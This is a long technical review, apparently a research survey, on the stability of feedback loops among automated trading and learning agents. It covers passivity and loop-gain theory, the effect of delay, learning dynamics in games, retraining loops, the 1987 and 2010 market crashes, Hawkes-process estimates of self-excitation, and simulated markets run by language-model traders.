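Applied directly, the small-gain theorem cannot show that the stable version of this market is stable. The price accumulates orders and so, like the price-correcting agents earlier, has no finite gain. Bounding the traders' gain would not help either, because the bound reflects only their combined reaction strength of up to 5.5, which would be the same if all fifteen were momentum traders. The argument works if we treat the value traders as part of the price mechanism, which then has a gain of 1/3. The loop gain with the momentum traders is then 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83, below the limit of 1. But this step relies on information about direction, namely that value traders sell when the price is high.

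Passivity handles the same market by bookkeeping. *Passivity and Passivity Indices of Nonlinear Systems Under Operational Limitations using Approximations* (2019) defines two indices. The input index is the largest ν for which the system remains passive after subtracting νu² from the power it receives, and the output index is the largest ρ for which it remains passive after subtracting ρy². A positive index is an excess of passivity and a negative one a shortage. With the price as input and sales as output, each value trader has an input index of 0.3 and each momentum trader one of −0.5. All of them see the same price and their orders add up, so their indices add up too:

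10 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The value traders' stabilizing effect offsets the momentum traders' destabilizing effect. The same sum works when traders' orders aren't proportional to the mispricing. A value trader counts for 0.3 if it always sells at least 0.3 units per dollar of overpricing, and a momentum trader counts for −0.5 if it never buys more than 0.5 units per dollar. Someone checking the market needs to know the minimum response of the traders who stabilize it and the maximum response of those who don't. The minimum must also hold for large mispricings, so a value trader that stops selling at a position limit no longer meets it.

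*A Feedback Stability Theorem for Frequency-dependent Compensation* (Jane-Soneira, Stomberg and colleagues, 2026) restates the textbook stability condition for two general systems in opposing feedback: the first system's input index plus the second's output index must be positive, and so must the second's input index plus the first's output index. A lossless price has indices of 0, so the traders, taken together, need a positive input index and a positive output index. With a net strength of 0.5, they can have both, for instance ν = 0.25 and ρ = 1.

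A test that uses one index per system can still be too strict, because each index records the worst case over all speeds of movement. A trader who buys after recent rises, for instance, has a shortage mainly when prices move quickly, since a slow drift gives little recent change to follow. Jane-Soneira and colleagues prove a version of the condition for linear systems that compares the indices at each frequency. In their example, the two systems have shortages at different frequencies, the first only around one cycle every ten seconds. The sums of the indices stay positive at every frequency, so the loop is stable. None of the 1,600 combinations of fixed indices they tried on the same pair satisfied the textbook condition. Engineers already use frequency-by-frequency indices to check power converters, but the new theorem does not extend to nonlinear agents.

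### The effect of delay

Delay can make a value trader destabilize the price, just as it kept the late price-correcting agent cycling. The delay doesn't change the trader's gain, but it undermines the trader's passivity. When the price swings with a period of twice the delay, the trader buys when the price is high and sells when it is low, and its contribution at that frequency falls from 0.3 to −0.3.

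The longest tolerable delay follows from the test that Ponomarev builds on, which requires either the gain or the timing to be acceptable at each frequency. K is the traders' total strength, D is the delay, and ω is the speed of a swing in radians per minute, where a full cycle is 2π radians. A price that accumulates orders responds to a swing of speed ω with a gain of 1/ω and lags it by a quarter of a cycle.

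- For swings faster than K, the loop gain K/ω is below 1 and they die out whatever the timing.
- For slower swings, the total lag must stay short of half a cycle. The price uses up a quarter, so the delay may add less than another quarter, which means ωD < π/2.

The hardest case is a swing with ω = K, so the market is stable if

K × D < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

In this market the limit is exact, and at the limit the price swings forever with a period of four times the delay. The price-correcting agents in the first section, which act in rounds, follow nearly the same rule. With information ten rounds old, their true limit was 0.15, close to π/2 divided by 10, which is 0.157.

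In the example market, it matters a great deal which traders are late:

| Traders in the market | Who is late | Longest delay at which the price settles |
|---|---|---|
| Ten value traders | all | 31 seconds |
| Ten value, five momentum | all equally | 3 minutes 8 seconds |
| Ten value, five momentum | only the value traders | 21 seconds |
| Ten value, five momentum | only the momentum traders | no limit |

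If all traders react with the same delay, momentum traders make the market more tolerant of that delay, because they cancel most of the value traders' strength and K falls to 0.5. The danger arises when momentum traders are fast and value traders are slow. If value traders react immediately and only momentum traders are late, the value traders' strength of 3 outweighs the momentum traders' delayed push of 2.5 at every frequency, so no delay can destabilize the price.

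Acting in rounds also adds delay, because each order is based on a price that becomes outdated before the next round. This is why the price-correcting agents had a limit of 2 even with up-to-date information. Passivity therefore allows arbitrarily strong reactions only if agents react without delay, and real software always takes some time to react.

### Learning as half of a feedback loop

A learning agent's response to the same signal changes over time, so no fixed formula can describe it. One can instead treat the learning rule as a system that takes in a stream of payoffs and outputs a strategy. The game completes the loop by turning all the agents' strategies back into payoffs.

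The standard setting is a population game. *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games* (Mabrok and Shamma, 2016) describes this as a game in which the population is large enough to treat as continuous and each group's payoff depends on the makeup of the whole population. Drivers choosing between roads are an example. The same equations describe a single agent that randomizes, if the probability of choosing a road replaces the share of drivers on it.

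The decisive property of the game is whether it is contractive. Let x and y be two possible mixes of strategies, each a list of shares, and let F give the payoff to every strategy. The game is contractive if

(x − y)·(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ 0

for every pair of mixes, and strictly contractive if equality holds only when x = y. In other words, strategies that gain followers must on balance lose payoff relative to those that lose followers. Suppose a tenth of all drivers move from road A to road B, so that A becomes two minutes faster and B one minute slower. The sum is −0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.3, as the condition requires. A messaging app fails the test, because it becomes more useful with every user who joins. So does a trading strategy that pays better the more money follows it. The name has little to do with contraction, which concerns distances between states. Earlier papers use the term "stable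 games".

Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed that a large class of learning rules settles in such games. According to *Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2018), Michael Fox and Jeff Shamma traced this in 2013 to δ-passivity, a modified form of passivity that uses rates of change in place of the signals themselves. Roughly, when a strategy's payoff rises, its share must tend to rise too. They showed that the same learning rules have this property and used it to prove stability in a wider class of games.

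Payoffs in this wider class of games may also depend on past strategies, as when a road takes time to clear. Mabrok and Shamma proved the converse, that if a learning rule lacks the passivity property, some game in this class makes it unstable. A developer who does not know which of these games an agent will play therefore cannot rely on a weaker property to guarantee stability.

### Which learning rules pass

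Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025), in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, classify common learning rules by their type of passivity and their regret. Regret is the cumulative payoff that some fixed strategy would have earned minus what the learner earned. A rule has finite regret if this difference never exceeds a constant, whatever the payoffs and however long the game lasts. Abdelraouf and colleagues use the result that if a rule is passive from payoffs to the difference between its own strategy and any fixed one, its regret can never exceed the energy stored at the start. For the replicator rule with three strategies and an even starting mix, the bound is ln 3, or about 1.1 units of payoff in total.

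| Learning rule | How shares change | Finite regret | Kind of passivity | Resting point in a strictly contractive game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | each strategy grows in proportion to its lead over the average payoff | yes | around each equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
| Direct projection | the mix moves straight towards higher payoffs | yes | around each equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
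| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | players move to strategies that beat the average | no | in rates of change | Nash equilibrium |
| Smith | players compare pairs of strategies and move to the better one | no | in rates of change | Nash equilibrium |
| Target projection | the mix moves towards the valid mix nearest to itself plus the payoffs | no | in rates of change | Nash equilibrium |
| Logit | the mix moves towards a randomized response to current payoffs | no | in rates of change | logit equilibrium |
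| Exponential replicator | a randomized response to a fading average of past payoffs | no | around each equilibrium | logit equilibrium |

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies. At a logit equilibrium, players favor better strategies but still choose partly at random. Abdelraouf and colleagues conclude that every rule on their list reaches the Nash equilibrium in strictly contractive games, but this conclusion is too broad for the last two rules. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (Gao and Pavel, 2018) gives an example with three strategies, where the Nash equilibrium has shares of 55, 27 and 18 percent. At a standard level of randomness, the exponential replicator settles at 40, 32 and 27 percent.

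For rules with finite regret, the proof of convergence takes one line. Let x* be the Nash equilibrium and V the energy stored relative to it. Then

dV/dt ≤ F(x)·(x − x*) < F(x*)·(x − x*) ≤ 0.

The first step follows from passivity, the second from strict contractiveness, and the third from the definition of a Nash equilibrium, since no other mix earns more at the equilibrium payoffs. The energy therefore keeps falling until the mix reaches x*.

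This argument fails for the simplest case, a game between two agents whose payoffs are listed in a table. Gao and Pavel show that such a game can satisfy the contractive condition only with equality. Zero-sum games do so because one player's gain is the other's loss. The game then removes no energy, so the agents settle only if the learning rule removes some.

### Friction in the learning rule

The exponential replicator has this loss built in. Each agent keeps a score for every action, lets the influence of old payoffs fade, and picks actions at random, favoring high scores. The temperature parameter sets how random the choice is. Gao and Pavel prove that agents using this rule settle in any contractive game at any positive temperature, provided there are only finitely many isolated resting points. In games that are not contractive, the agents still settle if the temperature exceeds the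 game's shortage of passivity.

The main example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −l. The game has a shortage of (l − 1)/2 when l is above 1. In simulations at a temperature of 1, the agents settled on playing all three moves equally often when l was 1, 2.5 or 5, but cycled endlessly when l was 8.

For l = 8, the theorem requires a temperature above 3.5, but the resting point becomes stable at about 1.17. Part of the gap comes from a loose bound on how strongly the random choice reacts to the scores. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) prove a bound half as large in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, and using it in Gao and Pavel's argument lowers the threshold to 1.75.

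Raising the temperature too far makes agents choose almost at random and ignore what they have learned. Another way to steady them is to penalize rapid changes of strategy. Gao and Pavel, and later Abdelraouf and colleagues, subtract a term from each action's payoff that is proportional to how far the action's current probability exceeds its recent running average. When the agents are at rest, the probability equals its average and the term is zero, so the penalty doesn't move the resting point. In the rock-paper-scissors game with l = 8, this penalty was enough for the agents to settle at a temperature of 1.

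### Cycles and chaos despite low regret

The replicator rule has no such friction, and Abdelraouf and colleagues describe it as lossless. In a zero-sum game, it behaves like the weight on the frictionless spring. Two replicator learners playing matching pennies circle the equilibrium forever because the stored energy never changes. Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that a broad family of no-regret rules also cycles in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every strategy. The learners repeatedly return close to their starting point without settling. When such learners update in rounds, the delay adds energy, and James Bailey and Piliouras showed that one of the most common rules then spirals away from the equilibrium.

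In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer found that the motion can also be chaotic when two simple learners play a zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties favor one of them. Tobias Galla and Farmer later generated two-player games with many moves and random payoffs. Learners with short memories tended to settle, but cycles and chaos were common when memories were long and one player's gains tended to be the other's losses. This fits the energy account, in which forgetting acts as friction.

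Low regret does not rule out any of this, because regret compares total payoffs over time. In matching pennies, a learner that circles the equilibrium plays heads half the time on average and earns about as much as any fixed strategy would have, so its regret stays below a small constant while its behavior keeps swinging. Abdelraouf and Shamma explain that if all players use no-regret rules, the pattern of play averaged over time approaches a kind of equilibrium, but the strategies in use at any moment may not settle. When pricing or trading agents behave this way, the swings themselves can do harm, because customers pay the current price rather than the average.

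Learners with finite regret can still earn different amounts. The standard replicator rule and an anticipatory version, which extrapolates recent payoffs slightly, both have finite regret, but Abdelraouf and Shamma show that the anticipatory version earns at least as much in every environment.

This guarantee can fail if the replicator rule receives its payoffs through a filter that smooths and delays them. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that the rule's regret can then grow without limit. In their example, two options have payoffs that rise and fall in opposite phase, and always choosing either one gives an average of zero. The delayed learner averages −0.106 because, like the slow value traders, it keeps moving to the better option late.

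These results assume that the agent follows a known formula and can see or estimate the payoff each option would have given. No comparable formula describes how a language-model agent adapts to what it reads, so the theorems do not yet cover such agents.

### Retraining as a slow loop

A model that never changes while in use can still be part of a learning loop if its developer retrains it on data that its own outputs have influenced. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this situation performative prediction. They considered a developer who repeatedly collects fresh data, fits the best model to it and deploys that model. Three quantities determine whether the sequence settles:

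- s, how far the data shifts when the model changes by one unit;
- β, how strongly the slope of the model's error responds to a shift in the data;
- γ, how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit.

A change in the model shifts the data by at most s times as much, and retraining on that data changes the next model by at most sβ/γ times the original change. If sβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single model that best fits the data it generates. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence can fail once sβ/γ reaches 1. This ratio is a loop gain, where each retraining is one trip around the loop. The model that retraining converges to may not be the one that would serve users best, since another model might induce data that is easier to predict.

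Suppose a navigation app predicts the travel time on a road. Drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, so the actual time is 40 minutes minus 1.2 times the prediction. The only prediction that comes true is 18.2 minutes. If the app starts at 20 and adopts the latest observed time at each retraining, its predictions run 20, 16, 20.8, 15.0, 22.0, and the swings keep growing. If it moves only halfway to the observed time at each retraining, its predictions run 20, 18, 18.2 and settle.

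Cautious retraining works here because the feedback is opposing. Feedback can also be reinforcing, as when a forecast of high sales attracts buyers. If each extra predicted sale causes 1.1 real ones, moving the forecast only halfway slows the growth from 10 percent per retraining to 5 percent but doesn't stop it.

With several learners, the reactions add up. Suppose five navigation apps predict the time on the same road, and each extra minute in any one app's prediction shortens the actual time by 0.3 minutes. Each app alone has a loop gain of 0.3 and would easily meet the stability condition. If all five retrain together, the loop gain is 1.5 and the swings grow.

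Adhyyan Narang and colleagues worked out a general condition in 2022. Let sᵢ be the response of learner i's data to changes in all the models together, and let α take the place of γ for the learners' joint problem. Repeated retraining converges if

√(Σ(sᵢβᵢ/α)²) < 1.

For the five apps, each sᵢ is 0.3 × √5 ≈ 0.67 and the left side is again 1.5. Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu proved that several learners predicting the same outcome settle if they update cautiously enough, and that faster updating can lead to chaos.

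Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model a loop between AI systems and the people who spread information. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Resharing multiplies errors by α, here a measure of how strongly the network amplifies. Checking and forgetting remove a share δ of all errors, and a regulator's filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone. The AI then retrains partly on what people are spreading. Setting the spectral radius of this two-part loop below 1 gives

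(1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

The condition does not depend on the proportion of fresh data in each retraining, so retraining more slowly delays a runaway in this model but cannot prevent one.

Bos and Bosi conclude that stability requires more filtering as people rely more on AI, provided that society would be stable without AI, but their own condition does not support this. The condition requires a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and (1 − δ)(1 − κ) to be below 1. If society is stable without AI, α(1 − δ) is below 1. The other number is also below 1, even with no filter, so the average is below 1 whatever share μ of information AI supplies. Errors can run away only if human resharing amplifies them by itself, and in that case more AI makes the modelled system more stable. With α = 1.5, δ = 0.2 and no filter, the average is 1.16 when AI supplies 10 percent of information and 0.96 when it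 supplies 60 percent.

This odd result comes from the assumption that retraining at most copies the average error in circulation. If retraining instead multiplies the error it picks up by a factor g, the second term in the brackets becomes gμ(1 − κ), and AI can destabilize a society that would be stable without it. With α = 1, δ = 0.2, no filter and AI supplying half of all information, this happens once g exceeds 1.5. Whether AI destabilizes the loop therefore depends on how much retraining magnifies the errors in the training data, a quantity that Bos and Bosi's model leaves out.

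## How close to runaway have automated markets come?

At least one automated market has gone into runaway amplification. On 6 May 2010, American share-index futures fell faster and faster until the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices then recovered. In October 1987, automated selling rules probably deepened a much larger crash, but how much is still disputed. Researchers have also tried to estimate the loop gain from everyday trading records. Their estimates range from well below 1 to almost exactly 1. According to the latest work, much of that spread comes from an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

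### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance is a trading rule that limits a fund's losses by selling shares as prices fall. In one simple version, the fund sets a floor and holds shares worth three times the amount by which its value exceeds the floor. A $100 million fund with a floor of $80 million holds $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If shares fall 10 percent, the fund is worth $94 million, which is $14 million above the floor, so it should hold $42 million in shares. Its shares are now worth $54 million, so it sells $12 million of them, a fifth of the value of its original holding.

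A fund that follows this rule is a momentum trader, because it sells when the price is low. Most of these funds sold index futures, contracts that track a share index, because they were quicker to trade than hundreds of separate shares. When futures became cheaper than the shares themselves, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares to profit from the gap. Share prices then fell, and the funds had to sell again.

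The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), or Brady Commission, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of assets, 2 to 3 percent of the American stock market. Prices dropped about 10 percent in the days before Monday 19 October 1987. The insurers' formulas then called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they sold almost $2 billion of shares and about $4 billion of futures, which was over 40 percent of futures volume excluding market makers' trades. The S&P 500 fell about 20 percent that day.

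The commission traced the first decline to news about the trade deficit and to a tax proposal that hurt takeover stocks. It blamed the further fall on insurers and a few mutual funds that sold regardless of price, and on other institutions that sold because they expected the insurers to keep selling. These findings establish the insurers' share of the selling but don't show how much of the fall that selling caused.

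The loop gain depends on how much of the fall their sales caused. If they caused 30 percent of Monday's fall, each 1 percent drop led through their selling to another 0.3 percent, a loop gain of 0.3. But after a 20 percent fall they were supposed to sell $24 billion to $36 billion, four to six times the $6 billion they managed to sell. If each dollar sold had moved prices by the same amount, selling the full amount would have raised the loop gain from 0.3 to between 1.2 and 1.8. Slow execution may therefore have kept this loop from running away.

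The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, doubted that a spiral explained the crash. It argued that the theory rests on assumptions that may not match how firms traded (CFTC, 1988). It said the theory describes at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices, caused by a general fall in what shares were worth. What happened next gives this view some support. On 20 October the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash, the Chicago exchange temporarily suspended futures trading, and companies announced share buybacks. The slide stopped, but at the end of the month the futures were still 24 percent below their August high.

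*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023), however, compares several crashes with a general formula for market impact, which is how far an order of a given size should move prices. The paper finds that the 1987 fall was close to what the formula predicts from the quantity sold. If the formula is right, the selling was large enough to account for the fall without any change in what shares were worth.

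*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) offers an explanation of how $6 billion of selling, only about 0.2 percent of the value of American shares, could have such a large effect. In its model, investors treat a falling price as a sign that someone knows bad news, so they hold back instead of buying. The market can then absorb much less selling, and a crash can occur even with relatively little hedging. According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, insured assets worth 5 percent of the market can set off a 30 percent fall in the 1990 model if nobody knows of the insurers' plans. Roughly half that share of the market was insured in 1987, so the figure illustrates the mechanism and does not measure the real crash. Hayne Leland had a stake in the question because he co-invented portfolio insurance and his firm sold it.

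The economist Merton Miller suggested that insurers could have brought in buyers sooner by announcing their sales in advance. Insurers would still have followed the same selling rule, but their sales would have moved prices less, which would have lowered the loop gain.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the 2010 crash from trading records. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. The high-frequency traders in their account are firms whose programs trade many times a second and hold positions only briefly.

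| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aims for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The program, high-frequency traders and others sell together, and the futures fall about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, rapidly passing them to one another, and end up with only about 200 more than before. |
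| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilize, then recover. |
| 2:51 | The sale ends. |
| 3:08 | The futures are back near their level before the drop. |

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes most of this timeline from the regulators' report. The details of the fourteen seconds before the pause come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

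The 9 percent rule created a feedback loop. The program's sales led high-frequency traders to pass contracts around, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle thinks this "hot potato" trading probably increased the temporary effect on prices. Kyle and Obizhaeva's comparison supports this view. The 2010 fall was larger than the quantity sold would predict, and they attribute the difference to the speed of selling.

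The volume loop could have sustained itself, however, only if each contract the program sold caused about 11 contracts of trading, because 9 percent of 11 is roughly 1. The program's own sales made up about 9 percent of volume, so practically all trading in the market would have had to be a reaction to them. The loop therefore probably sped up the sale for most of the episode without running away by itself. The final seconds were more dangerous. High-frequency traders traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, which was 49 percent of volume, so total trading came to about 55,000 contracts. If that pace had lasted a full minute, the program would have had to sell about 21,000 contracts in the next minute, compared with its average of about 2,700 a minute until then.

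A loop through price more likely pushed the gain above 1. As the price fell, some traders sold what they had just bought and others withdrew their buy orders, so each sale moved the price more. With 1 percent of the usual buy orders left, an order of a given size moves the price very roughly a hundred times as far. A loop whose gain is normally 0.02 would then have a gain of 2, even if every trader reacted as before. High trading volume hid the danger, and the SEC and CFTC warned in their joint report (2010) that volume is not a reliable sign of how easily a market can absorb orders.

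What the selling program did after the pause supports this explanation. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 in roughly six minutes while prices were rising. The number of willing buyers had changed, while the program was following the same rule at more than twice its earlier pace, so its sales alone cannot explain the fall.

During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. This stopped both loops at once and gave slower buyers time to respond before an auction set the reopening price. But the pause covered only the futures. Prices of individual companies' shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after 2:45, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 percent above or below the 2:40 price.

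### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the E-mini on 6 May and the three days before, across more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. From second to second, these accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this pattern did not change during the crash. Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Just before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply.

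In a feedback loop, high-frequency traders could have caused the crash without changing their behavior, because loop gain depends on market impact as well as on the trader. The same reaction can be harmless when many buyers are waiting and destabilizing when few are. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that the unchanged pattern shows high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although readers often interpret it that way. The finding does rule out the simple explanation that the programs suddenly malfunctioned or switched to a more aggressive strategy.

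Other explanations mostly concern why buyers were so scarce. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that, in the hours before the crash, the traders who normally supply buy and sell offers faced an unusually high risk of loss. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that arbitrage between the futures and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Each of these could have weakened the market beforehand, and all are compatible with a feedback loop then causing the crash itself.

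The selling program's role is also disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

### Estimating how much trading triggers more trading

Crashes are rare, so researchers have looked for signs of feedback in ordinary trading. Their usual tool is the Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely, as an earthquake does with its aftershocks. It gives the rate of events at time t as

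λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news. Each past event, at time tᵢ, adds a contribution φ that fades with time. The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. The sum works as it does for loop gain, so each outside event leads on average to 1/(1 − n) events in all. With n = 0.75, for example, three of every four events are reactions to earlier ones.

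The events in these studies are usually changes in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. The model normally ignores the size of each change, and the simplest versions also ignore its direction. The branching ratio is therefore a loop gain for activity, not price. Each price change by one of the two Amazon booksellers triggered exactly one by the other, so their branching ratio was 1. It would also have been 1 if they had undercut each other and their prices had shrunk towards zero.

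In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted the model to E-mini data from 1998 to 2010 in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The branching ratio rose from about 0.3 in the first two years to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onward, a rise they attributed to algorithmic trading. It reached 0.95 during the flash crash, but stayed at its normal level on 27 April 2010, when a downgrade of Greece's debt caused a similar fall with similarly heavy trading.

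On 6 May the ratio was already unusually high at 2:30, two minutes before the large sale began. Filimonov and Sornette saw this as a possible early warning. But 5 percent of ordinary readings exceed their alarm threshold, and they compared only two days, which is too few to show how often it would raise false alarms.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found instead that the branching ratio in the same market stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They fitted two months of data at a time and allowed the influence of an event to fade over days instead of minutes. To explain the rise reported earlier, they simulated markets in which the ratio was exactly 1 but reactions grew faster over the years. When they fitted these simulations in 30-minute windows, as Filimonov and Sornette had done with the market data, the ratio appeared to climb. By this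 account, automation made feedback faster without changing its amount.

### Why estimates near 1 may be too high

An estimate of the branching ratio, n, can be too high when the rate of outside events changes. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) estimates n from only the average and the variance of the number of events in a window. In a Hawkes process, events come in bursts, and over long windows the variance divided by the average is close to 1/(1 − n)². Suppose instead that no event triggers another, but the outside rate alternates between 50 and 150 events per window. The average is 100 and the variance is 2,600, so the formula gives n ≈ 0.80 when the true value is 0.

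Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed the same bias in full statistical fits. Mixtures of independent events with changing rates produced estimates near 1. They also found that unusually long gaps between events and details of how the model treats very short delays biased estimates upward. They concluded that the data did not support a ratio near 1. Hardiman and Bouchaud conceded that their own conclusion holds only if Hawkes processes describe markets exactly. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, again warned that poorly handled trends and shifts make feedback look stronger and longer-lasting than it is.

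The most recent work suggests that neither side can win with this number. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, refitted one month of Intel share prices six times and changed only how often the outside rate could vary:

| Outside rate may change every | Branching ratio | Further price moves triggered within one second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.18 | 0.100 |
| 10 minutes | 0.27 | 0.102 |
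| 30 minutes | 0.44 | 0.103 |
| 60 minutes | 0.51 | 0.103 |
| 110 minutes | 0.59 | 0.103 |
| day | 0.74 | 0.103 |

A burst of trading that lasts a few minutes could be a reaction to earlier trades or to continuing news. The model attributes the burst to news if the outside rate is allowed to vary quickly, and to feedback otherwise. Standard statistical criteria disagree about which version fits best. The values in the last column barely change between versions, so the fast part of the feedback can be measured even though the total cannot.

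Lee also found that about half of the recorded quote changes in such shares are artifacts. Exchanges' updates reach the central data feed at slightly different times, so one price move can appear as two within a millisecond. Without a correction, the estimate of triggering within one second is about three times too high.

With the correction, triggering still increases when markets are busy. It was about twice as strong on days when companies' shares reacted to their earnings reports, and 35 percent stronger on days when the Federal Reserve announced interest-rate decisions. Measurements from quiet days would therefore overstate the safety margin on busy days, when it is most needed. Even the corrected model fails statistical tests, partly because real prices reverse direction more often than it allows.

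Studies of other markets continue to report high ratios. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) puts Bitcoin's ratio at 0.75. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (Jhabli, AlSkaif and colleagues, 2026) found that about 95 percent of orders in the Dutch market for electricity traded shortly before delivery were reactions to earlier orders, in both calm and stressed conditions. Under stress, activity in quarter-hour contracts affected hourly ones after an average of 0.9 seconds, down from 6. Trading in this market also speeds up as delivery approaches, and the model will count some of that increase as feedback unless its outside rate follows the trend closely.

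### What trading records reveal about agents that reason

The sellers at the center of both crashes followed rules simple enough to state in one sentence. But nobody could have calculated the loop gain from those rules alone, because it also depended on how many buyers would stay in the market. For agents that reason, including traders built on language models, the selling rule is also unknown.

The 1987 records include reasoning agents, the people who traded alongside the insurers. Some worked out that the insurers would have to keep selling and sold first, which deepened the fall. In Gennotte and Leland's model, investors who know that the selling isn't prompted by bad news buy instead, which limits the fall. Reasoning about other traders can therefore raise or lower the loop gain, depending on why the agents think the others are selling.

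Hawkes estimates can also overstate feedback when agents resemble one another. Suppose ten agents trade on the same news after different delays. The model may count the first trade as an outside event and the other nine as reactions to it, although no agent responded to any other. Lee notes that the method measures whether past events help predict later ones, which is weaker than causation. Agents that share a language model but take different amounts of time to reason could produce this pattern, so a high ratio could reflect monoculture instead of a feedback loop.

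The method also requires behavior to stay the same throughout the period it analyzes. Lee pooled a month of trading at a time because single days, with 500 to 4,000 events, were too short to estimate the slower reactions. If an agent changed its strategy after a bad week, the estimate would average its behavior before and after the change, and might describe neither.

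## Do trading agents built on language models amplify price moves?

In simulated markets, trading agents built on language models mostly pull prices toward fair value. They can amplify price moves in markets where high forecasts push prices up, and they drive prices far from fair value when they all read the same misleading commentary. In the most detailed simulation so far, the danger comes mainly from automatic risk rules, which make many agents sell at once regardless of which model advises them. All of this evidence is experimental, because there is not yet large-scale data on how such agents trade in real markets.

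### Forecasts that set the price they forecast

In spring 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. Six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds, and their average forecast largely determined the price. The experiment had two versions:

- reinforcing: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise
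- opposing: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise

A share market resembles the first, because traders who expect a higher price buy and so raise it. A crop market resembles the second, because farmers who expect a high price plant more and so lower it. Both markets have an equilibrium price of €60 and equally strong feedback. If everyone expects the last price to repeat, the loop gain is 20/21, or about 0.95, and any gap between the price and €60 halves every 14 rounds.

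| Market | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | large swings, which only some groups overcame | large, slow swings that did not settle | settled quickly, slightly above €60 |
| Opposing | settled within about 10 rounds | settled after about 25 rounds, with swings that sometimes grew first | settled in 10 to 15 rounds |

These agents could reread their own reasoning from the previous three rounds. When GPT-4 could reread only one round, it failed to settle in either market.

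Following trends destabilizes the opposing market much more easily than the reinforcing one. Under the price equations, if everyone forecasts the last price plus a share β of the latest change, the reinforcing market is stable as long as β is below 1.05, but the opposing market is stable only below 0.025. In the opposing market, the price jumps from one side of €60 to the other each round, so the latest change is about twice the price's distance from €60, and extrapolating it makes the next jump larger. In the reinforcing market, people on average added 0.67 of the latest price change to their forecasts, GPT-4 added about the same, and GPT-3.5 added more. In the opposing market, neither people nor models followed trends much.

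The models therefore did well to drop the habit in the opposing market. But their instructions specified the kind of market, which a real trader has to work out.

A loop gain near 1 magnifies a shared error, as GPT-4's resting price shows. In the reinforcing market, forecasts that average only 25 cents too high hold the price at €65. The same error moves the price by 12 cents in the opposing market.

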